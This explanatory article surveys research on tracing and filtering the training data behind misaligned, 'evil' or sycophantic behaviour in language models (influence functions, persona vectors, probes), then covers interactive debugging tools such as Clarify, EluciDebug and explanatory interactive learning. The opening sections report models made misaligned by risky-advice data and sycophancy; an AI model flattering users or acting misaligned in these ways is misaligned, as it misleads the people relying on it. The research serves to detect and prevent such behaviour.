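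The remaining examples were also bad advice, so a large fall in the misalignment rate was unlikely. But the result shows that some bad examples do much more damage than others, and that it isn't obvious which ones. When Paulo and colleagues removed the 20% of examples that a separate safety classifier rated most harmful, the misalignment rate did not change significantly.

Developers have used such tracing on their own products. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* mentions a 2025 case in which Anthropic found that certain datasets had led its model Claude to present details from fictional stories about misaligned AI as fact.

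### Screening examples with persona vectors

Researchers can also screen training examples with the model's activations. A persona vector is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a trait such as "evil" or sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Researchers find it, roughly, by averaging the model's activations over answers that show the trait and subtracting the average over answers that don't.

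Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, compared influence functions with several such methods, including a score that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025:

score = *v* · [*a*(training answer) − *a*(model's own answer)].

Here *v* is the persona vector, *a* stands for the activations on an answer, and the dot product measures how much further the training answer's activations point along *v* than those of the model's own answer to the same question. If the training answer reaches 3 along the "evil" direction and the model's own answer reaches 1, the score is 2, so training on this example would probably push the model towards the trait. If both reach 3, the score is 0, because the model already answers that way and has little to learn from the example. A faster version measures only the training answer, but it can flag examples that would barely change the model.

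Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets in which half of the examples were bad. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the trait, and in many cases the fast methods did about as well as influence functions. For 1,000 examples, influence functions took 1,161 seconds, the comparison with the model's own answer took 142 seconds, and the faster version took 57 seconds. Combining persona vectors with influence functions worked best, but it was as slow as influence functions alone.

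*Concept Influence* also tested real data, a public collection of conversations with an assistant. A summary of the paper from the research organisation FAR.AI reports that a model trained on only the 5% of examples ranked safest by the method that needed the least compute was as capable as one trained on the whole collection, and had a much lower "evil" score. This kind of screening can happen before any harm appears, but somebody has to name the trait first. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) try to relax that requirement by breaking down what a dataset would teach into concepts, so that people can decide which ones the model should learn.

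### Habits that filtering doesn't remove

In the 2026 post *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee first checked their methods on a fault they had planted. They fine-tuned a model on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. They then removed 6,000 examples, chosen in different ways, and retrained.

| Basis for choosing the 6,000 examples | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers |
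|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Changes in activations during training | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 5,837 | 0% |

A probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise a behaviour from activations, closely related to a persona vector. The language model that read the examples did best here. Choosing which examples to remove by changes in activations caught fewer bad examples than influence functions did but improved the model more, which fits Paulo and colleagues' finding that some bad examples do more damage than others.

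Rosser and Lee then tried to reduce ordinary habits of OLMo 3 7B, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, or telling users that their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the original data, and removed the 10% or 25% that each method ranked highest. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" along with a word such as "feeling", yet the model still told people that their feelings were valid after 10% of the data was removed. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce bold type either. The main exception was refusing harmful requests, which became rarer after filtering.

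This is probably because the model had already picked up most of these habits in earlier training, and almost any fine-tuning as an assistant brings them out. Training on coding problems alone produced many of them. Rosser and Lee used a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, so a full training run might respond differently.

Other results are similarly mixed. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* traced a harmful behaviour of OLMo 2 7B to its preference data (pairs of answers with one marked as better). Removing the 30,000 examples the method ranked highest reduced the behaviour by 63%. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) applied the same method to sycophancy, but removing 60,000 examples made no difference. Filtering seems to work when a behaviour comes from a distinct group of examples, and to fail when its sources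 are spread through the data or lie in earlier training. Adding clean data doesn't always help either, and *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that it can strengthen the effect of bad data.

### Describing the failure in words

Machine-learning researchers ran all these language-model experiments. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduced a tool that lets non-experts change the training of an image classifier by typing a short phrase.

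The user first sees photographs from one category, with the ones the classifier got right on one side and its mistakes on the other. They then complete a sentence saying that the AI is often wrong on images that contain a certain thing. For the cow classifier, most of the misclassified cows would be standing on sand, so the user might type "sand".

The software then uses CLIP to measure how well each photograph fits the phrase, and splits the photographs into those above and below a threshold. It also shows a score from 0 to 1 for how well the phrase separates errors from correct answers. If "sand" matched 80% of the wrong photographs and 30% of the right ones, it would correctly classify 80% of the errors and 70% of the correct answers. The average is 75%, halfway between chance (50%) and a perfect result (100%), so the score would be 0.5. A user who gets a low score can try another phrase,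 or look at the split to see whether CLIP matched the phrase to the wrong photographs.

Finally, the software applies the phrase to the training photographs and retrains the classifier's last layer. One version of the method gives the two groups equal total weight, so with 25 cows on sand and 475 on grass, each cow on sand would get 19 times the weight of a cow on grass, as in the calculation above. The other version concentrates on whichever group currently has the higher loss. In both versions, the user never has to pick or label a photograph. But one phrase covers only one category. If the user fixed the cows but not the camels, the background rule would still score 950 out of 1,450, or 66%.

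Lee and colleagues recruited 26 people online who had some programming experience but did not need to know any machine learning. The participants worked on Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which a classifier for blond hair can make mistakes because hair colour is correlated with gender. They spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset.

| Training method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
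|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Equal weight for each category | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| Clarify, average user | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Clarify, best user | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |
| Group DRO, with every group labelled | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

The best users did about as well as Group DRO, which needs a label for the background or gender in every training photograph. The average user's gain on Waterbirds was smaller, and average accuracy fell by 12 points. On CelebA, about two-thirds of the improvement over ordinary training could have come from giving blond and non-blond photographs equal weight. The figures for users also somewhat overstate their success, because they count only each person's most successful phrase. Lee and colleagues chose that phrase afterwards by measuring accuracy on the worst group, which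 someone with an unfamiliar dataset usually couldn't do.

Many participants typed "forest" or "trees" for Waterbirds, which is close to the actual fault. Others typed "eyes", "wings" or "birds". Some noticed that the CelebA classifiers often got dark blond and bleached hair wrong, a problem the researchers had not known about. Lee and colleagues also used the tool themselves on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found 31 weaknesses, such as sliding doors on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on the affected photographs from 21.1% to 28.7%, while overall accuracy fell by 0.2 points. The method depends on failures that a short phrase can describe and CLIP can recognise, so it may be of little use for medical scans.

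### Showing users the data or the model

Clarify shows people errors and leaves them to guess the cause. In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) asked what else would help domain experts improve a model. They used a classifier that predicts diabetes from eight measurements. It was trained on the records of 768 women and had a test accuracy of 80%. The records had obvious flaws, including many implausible zeros.

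Seventy people with healthcare experience, mostly under 30, each used one of three dashboards. One explained the data by showing each measurement's distribution and warnings about extreme values. Another explained the model by showing the most important measurements and typical decision rules. The third combined both. Participants had 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy by dropping measurements, limiting their ranges (for example, to exclude patients over 80), or choosing automatic corrections.

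The 18 people with the combined dashboard reached significantly higher accuracy than either of the other groups, and about 89% of them improved the model. They also found the task more demanding. The researchers excluded 22 of the 92 people recruited because they did not finish. If the busier dashboard led weaker participants to quit, excluding them would make the dashboard look better than it was.

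Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that explanations of the data are more useful than explanations of the model, but this experiment is weak evidence for that. The difference in accuracy between those two groups was not significant (p = 0.102). They report that 59.25% of the data group and 40% of the model group improved the classifier, but these percentages don't match the group sizes, which were 25 and 27 people respectively. The percentages would match if they were swapped, which would put the model group ahead, with 16 of 27 people improving the classifier compared with 10 of 25 in the data group.

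The interviews with 30 other participants, ten per dashboard, support the conclusion better. Sixteen of them found explanations of the model alone insufficient or hard to act on. Nurses already had views about which measurements matter in diabetes, and they couldn't tell from a ranking by the model what to change. Fourteen participants said that seeing the data helped them understand what had happened after a change.

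The goal of the task was higher accuracy, but accuracy can also rise when a user fits the model too closely to their own corrections. The three groups scored about the same on a test of how well they understood the system (p = 0.67), even though one group had improved the classifier considerably more. One interviewee who had seen only explanations of the model could tell that accuracy had risen and the explanations had changed, but had no idea why.

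## How does explanatory debugging work, and what did its main experiment find?

A model corrected through its training examples may not learn the intended lesson from them. Suppose Alice moves an email about hockey, sent by Bob, into her "sports" folder. She means that emails about hockey belong there, but the classifier may instead learn to file emails from Bob there. Explanatory debugging lets her state her reason. The system shows the words that led it to file a message in a folder, and she can add words, remove them or change how much they count.

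Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues proposed the approach in *Explanatory Debugging* (2010). Alice comes from a later paper by some of the same researchers. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues set out design principles in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015) and tested them with the EluciDebug tool. According to an overview of the field, *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), explanatory debugging was the first framework to explicitly use explanations in interactive machine learning.

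### The 2010 version

The first tool was meant for social scientists, who often spend hours giving each segment of a transcript a code such as "seeking information". A program could learn to do this from the first few segments the researcher codes, but training data is scarce because most studies have only a few participants and their own set of codes. The researcher must therefore be able to correct the program quickly.

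Before building anything, Kulesza and colleagues gave coded paper transcripts to nine psychology and human-computer interaction students with no experience of machine learning. A researcher had chosen the codes and the team had then changed 30% of them at random, but the students were told that a computer had chosen them. The students marked the mistakes and explained how the computer should have reasoned. They often pointed to combinations of words, such as "why does" at the start of a question, and to links between segments, but many text classifiers use neither kind of information.

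Almost all the students first assumed that the computer looked for single keywords. They then worked through a transcript with reasons printed beside the codes. Afterwards, in the same session, seven of the nine thought relationships between segments mattered, and five mentioned probabilities, although they still expected the computer to follow fixed rules.

The team then built a working program, AutoCoder, and tried it on 74 people, only one of whom had coded transcripts before. Each person tried two of its four versions. Every version showed the program's main reasons for a code and let people add their own by highlighting words. Some also gave more detail about the program's logic, such as the words whose absence had counted towards a code. Others gave more detail about its output, namely its confidence in each code and how often it used each one.

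Only the version that added detail about output and nothing else led to a significant improvement. Its users' programs scored 18% higher on average than programs that learned from the corrected codes without the users' reasons, though individual results ranged from 33% worse to 204% better. With the other versions, including the one with both kinds of detail, many of the users' corrections did more harm than good. Participants found the explanations about absent words especially confusing. Letting people see and correct the program's reasons was not enough by itself. The researchers could not tell whether the type of information or the way they displayed it had made the difference.

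### Seven principles

The 2015 principles draw on this work and on experiments from 2012 and 2013 about how explanations affect understanding. The first three principles concern the system's explanations, and the other four concern the user's corrections.

| Principle | What it requires | What EluciDebug does |
|---|---|---|
| Be sound | Don't describe the model as simpler than it is | Shows the actual word probabilities and folder sizes behind a prediction |
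| Be complete | Don't leave out anything important that the model uses | Lists every word the model uses |
| Don't overwhelm | Keep the explanation readable | Starts with only 10 words |
| Be actionable | Let people correct the model through the explanation | Lets users add and remove words, or drag a bar to change a word's importance |
| Be reversible | Let people take back a correction | Has an undo button with no limit |
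| Always honour feedback | Don't ignore a correction or let it fade | Rescales corrections as training data accumulates |
| Show incremental changes | Make even small effects visible | Marks rises and falls with arrows, and shades messages that have changed folder |

An explanation can be sound without being complete, or complete without being sound. An explanation that accurately describes the ten most important of the 10,000 words a model uses is sound but incomplete. One that describes a neural network as a short series of yes-or-no questions is unsound. Designers take both shortcuts to keep explanations readable, so the third principle is in tension with the other two.

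Kulesza and colleagues dealt with this mainly by shrinking the model. They decided that users could cope with 50 words at most, then found in tests without users that the classifier did about as well with 10. EluciDebug picks the 10 words with the highest information gain, which measures how much knowing whether a word appears in a message helps to predict the message's folder. Users of an earlier tool, described by Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues in *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (2011), had struggled to work out which of its many words to adjust.

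The principles about corrections are partly meant to keep people engaged. People tend to ignore an explanation if they can't see what they would gain from reading it, and an earlier study of learning thermostats found that people stop giving feedback when it seems to have no effect. The system includes an undo button because users can make a model worse, and because they may experiment more freely if they know they can go back.

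EluciDebug doesn't fully follow its own principles. When the user selects a message, the tool explains the prediction with a cloud of coloured words, in which a larger word counts more towards one folder. The user can't edit this cloud, so to correct a word they have to find it in a separate list at the bottom of the screen.

### How the classifier weighs words

EluciDebug looks like an email program and sorts messages between two folders, for example hockey and baseball. It uses a naive Bayes classifier, which gives each folder a score:

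score(folder) = P(folder) × P(word 1 | folder) × P(word 2 | folder) × …

P(folder) is the folder's share of the training messages, so it is 0.75 for the hockey folder if 30 of 40 labelled messages are about hockey. P(word | folder) is roughly the word's share of all the words in that folder's messages. A word that appears twice in the new message counts twice. The classifier picks the folder with the higher score, and its confidence is that score divided by the sum of both scores.

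The method is "naive" because multiplying the probabilities treats every word as separate evidence. "Stanley" and "cup" often appear together in messages about hockey because of the Stanley Cup, the sport's best-known trophy, but the classifier counts them as two independent clues.

The formula for a word's probability is

P(word | folder) = (*s* + *n*) / (*S* + *N*).

Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages, and *N* is the total for all the words the classifier uses. The smoothing term *s* is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1 for each word, and *S* is the sum of these terms for all the words. Without smoothing, a word that never occurred in the baseball training messages would have a probability of zero for that folder, and any message containing it would get a baseball score of zero.

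Suppose the classifier uses 10 words, and each folder's training messages contain 40 occurrences of them in total. "Stanley" occurs 3 times in hockey and never in baseball. With smoothing of 1, its probability is (1 + 3) / (10 + 40) = 4/50 for hockey and (1 + 0) / (10 + 40) = 1/50 for baseball, so it is four times as likely in a hockey message. "Player" occurs 9 times in each folder, so its probability is 10/50 in both. If the folders are the same size, the classifier assigns a message containing one "stanley" and one "player" to hockey with 80% confidence, while a message containing only "player" is a tie.

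### What one correction does

EluciDebug lets the user change the smoothing term *s*. A user who thinks "stanley" should count for more towards hockey drags the word's hockey bar upwards, and the software converts the bar's new height into a larger *s*.

Suppose this raises the hockey smoothing for "stanley" from 1 to 11. *S* for hockey includes every word's smoothing, so it rises from 10 to 20, and the denominator becomes 60.

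| | Hockey before | Hockey after | Baseball throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stanley" | 4/50 = 0.08 | 14/60 = 0.23 | 1/50 = 0.02 |
| "Player" | 10/50 = 0.20 | 10/60 = 0.17 | 10/50 = 0.20 |

"Stanley" is now almost 12 times as likely in hockey as in baseball, as the user wanted, and confidence in the message with both words has risen from 80% to 91%. But the probability of "player" in hockey has fallen, although the user did not adjust it. A message containing only "player" is now classified as baseball with 55% confidence, or 67% if the word appears four times.

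This happens because the probabilities of all the words in a folder have to add up to 1, so raising one word's probability lowers the others. Strengthening a few hockey words therefore pushes every message without them slightly towards baseball. The arrows and shading in EluciDebug would show that some messages had moved, but a user who thinks the correction only concerns "stanley" may not see why a message about players moved too.

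### Keeping a correction from fading

Suppose the user goes on labelling messages until each folder has 400 word occurrences instead of 40, and "stanley" has occurred 30 times in hockey. If the smoothing for "stanley" stayed at 11, its probability in hockey would be (11 + 30) / (20 + 400) = 41/420, or 0.098. Without the correction it would be 31/410, or 0.076. The correction almost tripled the probability at first, but now it would raise it by less than a third, because the 11 imaginary occurrences would be added to 30 real ones instead of 3.

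This would break the rule about honouring feedback, so EluciDebug increases the smoothing as the real counts grow. It keeps two ratios constant: a word's smoothing to its real occurrences, and total smoothing to total real occurrences. In the example, these ratios are 11 to 3 and 20 to 40. When the real counts reach 30 and 400, the smoothing terms become 110 and 200, so the probability is 140/600, which equals the 14/60 that the user set.

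In effect, the correction permanently multiplies the word's observed frequency, here by about 3.1. Labelling another thousand messages will not weaken that effect, so the user has to notice and reverse any mistaken correction.

### Half an hour of hockey and baseball

To test the tool, Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. Forty used the full version of EluciDebug. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word controls, in which they could only put messages into folders. The messages came from old internet discussion groups about hockey and baseball, which share words such as "player" and "team". The classifier started with five labelled messages on each sport, and another 1,185 messages were unlabelled. After a short tutorial and three minutes of practice on other topics, participants had 30 minutes to make the classifier's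 predictions as accurate as they could.

The researchers measured the result with a score called F1. Suppose 100 messages are about hockey, and a classifier puts 80 messages in the hockey folder, 60 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its hockey predictions that are right, is 60/80 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of hockey messages that it finds, is 60/100 = 0.60. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67.

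The F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low. If a classifier puts only one message in the hockey folder, and that message belongs there, its precision is perfect but its recall is 0.01, so its F1 is 0.02.

| Average per person | Explanations and word controls | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Times they opened a message | 151 | 296 |
| F1 with selected words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
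| F1 with all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Score on test of understanding, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

The row for selected words describes the classifiers that people worked with. In the labels-only version, the software reselected the 10 best words after every label. People with word controls chose the words themselves. On average, they added 34.5 words, removed 8.2, including most of the original 10, and adjusted the importance of a word 18.3 times. Their final classifiers scored 0.85, against 0.77 for the labels-only version.

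For the row on all words, the researchers retrained the classifiers afterwards on every word in the messages each person had labelled, and ignored the word corrections. The row therefore compares classifiers trained on 47 labels with classifiers trained on 182, and the ones trained on 182 performed much better.

The 0.94 is also the best result in the experiment. In half an hour, the people who only labelled messages provided enough information to train a better classifier than the other group built with word controls, but their version of the tool used only 10 words and left much of that information unused. Text classifiers usually use most or all of the words in their training data. The experiment therefore favours labelling messages and using an ordinary classifier when there are plenty of messages and they are quick to label.

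Word corrections work better than labels when examples are scarce or slow to label. Each action by participants with word controls raised F1 by 0.34% on average, compared with 0.16% for the labels-only group, and they were ahead within the first ten or so actions. But their actions took longer. They made about 108 in the half hour, or one every 17 seconds, while the other group made one every 10 seconds.

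The comparison on selected words was also slightly uneven, because people with word controls finished with about 36 words, while the labels-only group always had 10. But going from 10 words to 50 made no difference in the earlier tests, which suggests that the number of words wasn't the main reason for the gap.

Word controls seem to have discouraged people from labelling. Three of the 40 people with these controls labelled no messages, while the least active person in the other group labelled 56. Kulesza and colleagues thought that combining word controls with labelling might work best, and that a tool might need to remind people that labels are useful.

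### Stating the reason to a language model

People can now also state their reasons to a language model. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 non-programmers to build filters for unwanted YouTube comments. Each participant first labelled 100 comments according to their own taste, and the researchers later tested the filters on these comments. Each participant then spent 15 minutes on each of three methods: labelling comments, writing keyword rules, and describing to a large language model what it should remove.

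Filters based on descriptions had an F1 0.141 higher than filters based on labels and 0.105 higher than filters based on rules. Label and rule filters did not differ significantly. Description filters caught many more unwanted comments, but all three methods had about the same overall accuracy, so the advantage depends on how much a user minds missing them.

The descriptions worked quickly and then stopped improving. On average, people reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes. One participant said that thinking of 10 unwanted words out of 1,000 was enough, because the model would recognize the rest. This makes debugging harder, because nobody can inspect the other 990 words, whereas an EluciDebug user can read the full list. When people got stuck, some pasted misclassified comments into their descriptions or wrote the descriptions more like rules.

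### What the participants understood

After the half hour, Kulesza and colleagues tested people's mental models on a new pair of topics. Participants read three short messages about swimming and tennis and were told that the software had been trained only on these. They then predicted where it would file 12 new messages and explained why. A researcher who didn't know which version each person had used graded only the explanations, because guessing would give the right folder half the time.

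A single factor decided the prediction for each message. It could be an obvious word, such as the name of the sport, or a subtle word that happened to occur in the training messages but had no natural connection with the topic. It could also be the sizes of the folders.

| What decided the prediction (maximum score 8) | Explanations and word controls | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious words | 7.3 | 6.7 |
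| Subtle words | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Folder sizes | 1.8 | 0.6 |

(The labels-only scores add up to 10.1, not the 10.4 that the paper gives as their total.)

Most of the benefit came from the subtle words, the textual equivalent of grass in photographs of cows, which people who saw no explanations mostly missed. But during the test, only the people who had used the full tool had a list of the important words for swimming and tennis, like the one in EluciDebug. Some of the 6.8 may come from reading that list correctly. Reading the list is a useful skill, and the list would always be on screen in real use, but it is weaker evidence of people's mental model of the classifier.

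EluciDebug failed to explain the effect of folder sizes. It displayed the sizes in a bar chart beside every prediction, yet its users scored only 1.8 out of 8 on questions about them, which was not significantly better than the other group (p = 0.099). Most people in both groups got none of these questions right. For example, someone who had labelled 30 hockey messages and 10 baseball messages would see every message with neutral wording go to hockey with 75% confidence. They might search the word list for the cause and find nothing wrong with it. Either the chart was unclear or people didn't look at it.

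Kulesza and colleagues also found that people who understood the classifier better tended to build better ones. The correlation was only 0.282, so differences in understanding account for about 8% of the variation in people's F1 rankings. It was also calculated across both groups together. The group with explanations did better on the test and built better classifiers with the selected words, so this correlation could appear even if understanding made no difference within either group.

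### Explanations or controls?

People who used the full version of EluciDebug had both explanations and word controls, and the others had neither. The experiment therefore can't show whether people built better classifiers because they understood the model or because they could control which words it used.

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) varied explanations and feedback separately, using a naive Bayes classifier and messages about the same two sports. The researchers recruited 180 people online, who each read 20 messages with the classifier's predictions. Half also saw the three words that mattered most to each prediction. Within each half, some people gave no feedback, some confirmed or corrected the predicted sport, and others named three words that should matter to the prediction. The researchers applied the feedback to the classifier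 only after the sessions.

The classifier began with 76.5% accuracy. Word feedback raised it to 86.2% on average and label feedback to 83.6%. With either kind of feedback, seeing explanations changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. In a second experiment, with another 180 people and a classifier that began at 94.4%, the improvements were smaller and explanations again had no benefit. This suggests that EluciDebug's accuracy gains came mostly from its word controls.

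This experiment did not fully test explanatory debugging, because people couldn't see the effect of their feedback and then adjust it. The topic may also have made explanations unnecessary, since most people can think of hockey words without help. When people saw explanations of the weaker classifier, only 28% of the words they chose were ones it had highlighted, compared with 21% for people who saw no explanations. Explanations should matter more when the model depends on something a user would never think of, such as the subtle words in the 2015 test.

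Explanations can also frustrate people who have no way to respond to them. With the weaker classifier, people who saw explanations were more frustrated and trusted it less, while the opposite was true of those who could give feedback.

In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) held the explanations constant and varied how much control people had over the model. All 43 participants, mostly students, saw a model's rules for tasks such as predicting house prices. Some could only read the rules, while others could rewrite them and so change the model. Participants then predicted the model's answers before looking at the rules for each case. Depending on the task, those who only read the rules were right 61% to 67% of the time, and those who had edited them without help were right 81% to 89%.

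Some of that gap comes from the experiment's design. Chen and colleagues gave everyone guideline rules that deliberately conflicted with the model's training data. The editors could change the model to match the guidelines, whereas the readers had to predict the outputs of a model that contradicted the rules they had just learned. Editing also cut the model's accuracy on data like its training data from 78.9% to 59.8%, while raising its accuracy on data that fitted the guidelines from 49.5% to 71.4%.

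People rated the full version of EluciDebug as slightly more helpful, at 4.8 out of 6 against 4.3, but this doesn't show that it was, because people can perceive progress where there is none. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, had 144 people review a naive Bayes classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Everyone saw the five most important words for each passage. Some gave no feedback, some corrected the topic, and others also rewrote the list of words.

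The researchers told participants who gave feedback that the classifier was learning from it, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated. The classifier never changed, and was right 80% of the time in every round. All three groups still thought it became more accurate with each round, including the group that gave no feedback. Rewriting the words made no significant difference to participants' accuracy estimates or their trust. Honeycutt and colleagues found the same rise in perceived accuracy when they varied the order of the passages. EluciDebug's arrows, by contrast, show changes that have really happened.

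### A model small enough to explain

Hockey and baseball are easy topics for this kind of tool because each has a distinctive vocabulary that most people know, and 10 words are enough for a fairly good classifier. A filter for sarcasm or misinformation would be much harder to express as a list of words, even if its user understood the filter well.

The classifier was also simple enough to explain in full. It uses only the sizes of two folders and a probability for each word in each folder, all of which fit on one screen. Most users still missed the part about folder sizes. Kulesza and colleagues left open whether the approach would suit other kinds of model.

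Chen and colleagues extended the approach to small neural networks. Their software builds a decision tree that imitates the network, lets the user edit the tree, and converts the result back into a network. The trees gave the same answer as the networks in about 97% of cases, so the explanations were nearly sound. To keep the trees readable, the researchers limited them to four levels, which also limited the networks to about 150 units and the inputs to four or five measurements, such as a house's age and living area. A tree with ten levels would correspond to a network of about 20,000 units, still tiny by current standards, and could have 1,024 end points for the user to check.

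## Can people correct a neural network by correcting its explanations?

In EluciDebug, dragging a word's bar changes a number that the classifier uses, so correcting the explanation corrects the model. A neural network has no single number that sets how much "stanley" or sand counts towards an answer. Software can highlight the parts of a photograph that seem to have led to an answer, but the highlights are only measurements of the network, so redrawing them doesn't change it. The user has to correct the network through training, by adding new examples or changing the loss.

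### Why the explanation is an estimate

LIME, a widely used method, hides different parts of the photograph, records how the network's answer changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results, with the weights serving as the explanation. LIME tries only a random selection of the possible combinations of hidden parts, so two runs on the same photograph can give different explanations. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, ran it ten times for each prediction and kept the parts that came up most often.

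Another method, the input gradient, calculates how fast the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. It is much faster than LIME, taking 0.000045 seconds per explanation against 1.54 on small images of digits, as measured by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) in *Right for the Right Reasons*. But the gradient can mislead because it gives the slope at only one point. Suppose a network's score for "camel" depends only on *s*, the share of the background that is sand, and equals 3*s*² − 2*s*³. The score rises from 0 with no sand to 1 with all sand, but its slope, 6*s*(1 − *s*), is zero at both ends. For a camel in an all-sand desert, the gradient would be zero, as if sand didn't matter, although replacing the sand with grass would take the score from 1 to 0.

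Both methods give local explanations, which describe one prediction. Global explanations, such as the small decision trees that Chen and colleagues used to imitate their networks, describe the whole model. Editing a global rule changes many predictions at once, and *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* argues that users can foresee the result more easily. But such rules become too numerous to check as networks grow. Local explanations avoid this problem but can be ambiguous. If the highlights cover a red sports car, the network may be responding to cars, to sports cars, or to the color red.

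### Turning a correction into new examples

Teso and Kersting called their approach explanatory interactive learning. The system picks an unlabelled example, usually one the model is unsure about, and shows the user the model's prediction and a local explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the user marks the parts that should not have mattered. The system then makes several copies of the example, called counterexamples, changing a marked part in each but keeping the label. It adds them to the training data and retrains the model.

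Suppose the cow classifier correctly labels a cow on grass, and the software highlights the grass. The user marks the grass, and the software makes five copies of the cow on random backgrounds, on average half grass and half sand, all labelled "cow". If the user does this for 100 of the 1,000 photographs, the collection gains 500 copies. The background rule gets about 250 of them right, which brings its total to 1,200 out of 1,500 and lowers its accuracy from 95% to 80%. Correcting all 1,000 photographs would lower it to 57.5%. It would never reach 50%, because the original photographs stay in the collection. A model that uses shape would still score 100%.

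The software must also choose sensible replacements. Teso and Kersting allow random values or values from other examples of the same class. Values from other cow images would help little, since 95% of the cows stand on grass.

As with the emails, showing users the examples a model is least sure about can miss the faults behind its confident predictions. For example, a classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows will be confident about cows on grass, so users may not be shown those images.

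Teso and Kersting tested counterexamples on 70,000 small pictures of clothing. Each picture had a grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the type of clothing in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without counterexamples, a small network scored 48% on the test. One counterexample per training picture raised this to 82%, and five raised it to 86%. No person marked anything, because the software already had the squares' locations.

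In their experiments on simpler classifiers, the effect of corrections depended on the type of model. The task had two equally valid rules, and the corrections were meant to push the model towards one. A classifier built to use few features moved clearly towards the chosen rule, while one that spread its weight over many features barely moved.

The only human participants were 17 students, who answered a questionnaire but did not correct a model. They read three accounts of a model learning to classify tiny black-and-white images. The predictions were the same in each account, wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two, but the explanations differed. Six students believed the model had learned the correct rule when they saw no explanations, 11 when the explanations settled on the correct pixels, and 2 when the explanations did not. The explanations therefore influenced the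 students' trust in a reasonable direction. In an earlier version of the work, *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), Teso and Kersting warned that a barely trained model can produce arbitrarily bad explanations that confuse users, and suggested hiding explanations for the first few rounds.

### Penalising reliance on marked pixels

Ross and colleagues left the examples alone and changed the loss:

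loss = −Σₙ Σₖ *y*ₙₖ log *p*ₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (*A*ₙⱼ × ∂/∂*x*ₙⱼ Σₖ log *p*ₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here *n* runs over the photographs, *k* over the possible labels, and *j* over the pixels. The first term is the ordinary loss, in which *y* is 1 for the right label and 0 for the others, and *p* is the probability the network gives to a label, so the term is small when the right labels get high probabilities.

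The second term is new. In it, *A* is 1 for each pixel the user has marked as irrelevant and 0 for the rest. The derivative is the input gradient, which measures how fast the logarithms of the probabilities change with the pixel's value *x*. The term therefore grows when the output is sensitive to marked pixels. Photographs without marks add nothing to it, so the user doesn't have to mark every photograph. The third term keeps the network's weights θ small, a common precaution in training. λ₁ and λ₂ scale the second and third terms.

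The toy classifier with score = *a* × background + *b* × shape shows the effect of λ₁. Suppose every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A simplified loss is

(1 − *a* − *b*)² + λ*a*² + 0.1*b*².

The first part is zero whenever *a* and *b* add up to 1. The second is the penalty, because the slope of the score with respect to the background is *a*. The third stands in for the fact that shape is harder to learn. These values give the lowest loss:

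| λ | *a* | *b* (shape) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.83 |

A weak penalty leaves the model relying on the background, and a moderate one produces a mixture. Ross and colleagues found a similar mixture over a wide range of settings when they used the penalty to move a network from one rule to another. The toy model doesn't show what happens when the penalty is too strong, because *a* and *b* are separate. In a real network, the same weights process marked and unmarked pixels, and the network can make its output insensitive to the marked ones by giving the same answer for every photograph. When Ross and colleagues made λ₁ very large, their network did no better than random guessing.

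Choosing λ₁ by accuracy on held-back photographs, the usual method for such settings, may favour a model that uses the shortcut. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal. They found that a value ten times too large or too small made little difference.

They tested the method on handwritten digits with grey squares like those in the clothing pictures. A small network scored 96% on ordinary digits but 55% on the test with misleading squares. Penalising the network for relying on the squares brought its score back to the ordinary level.

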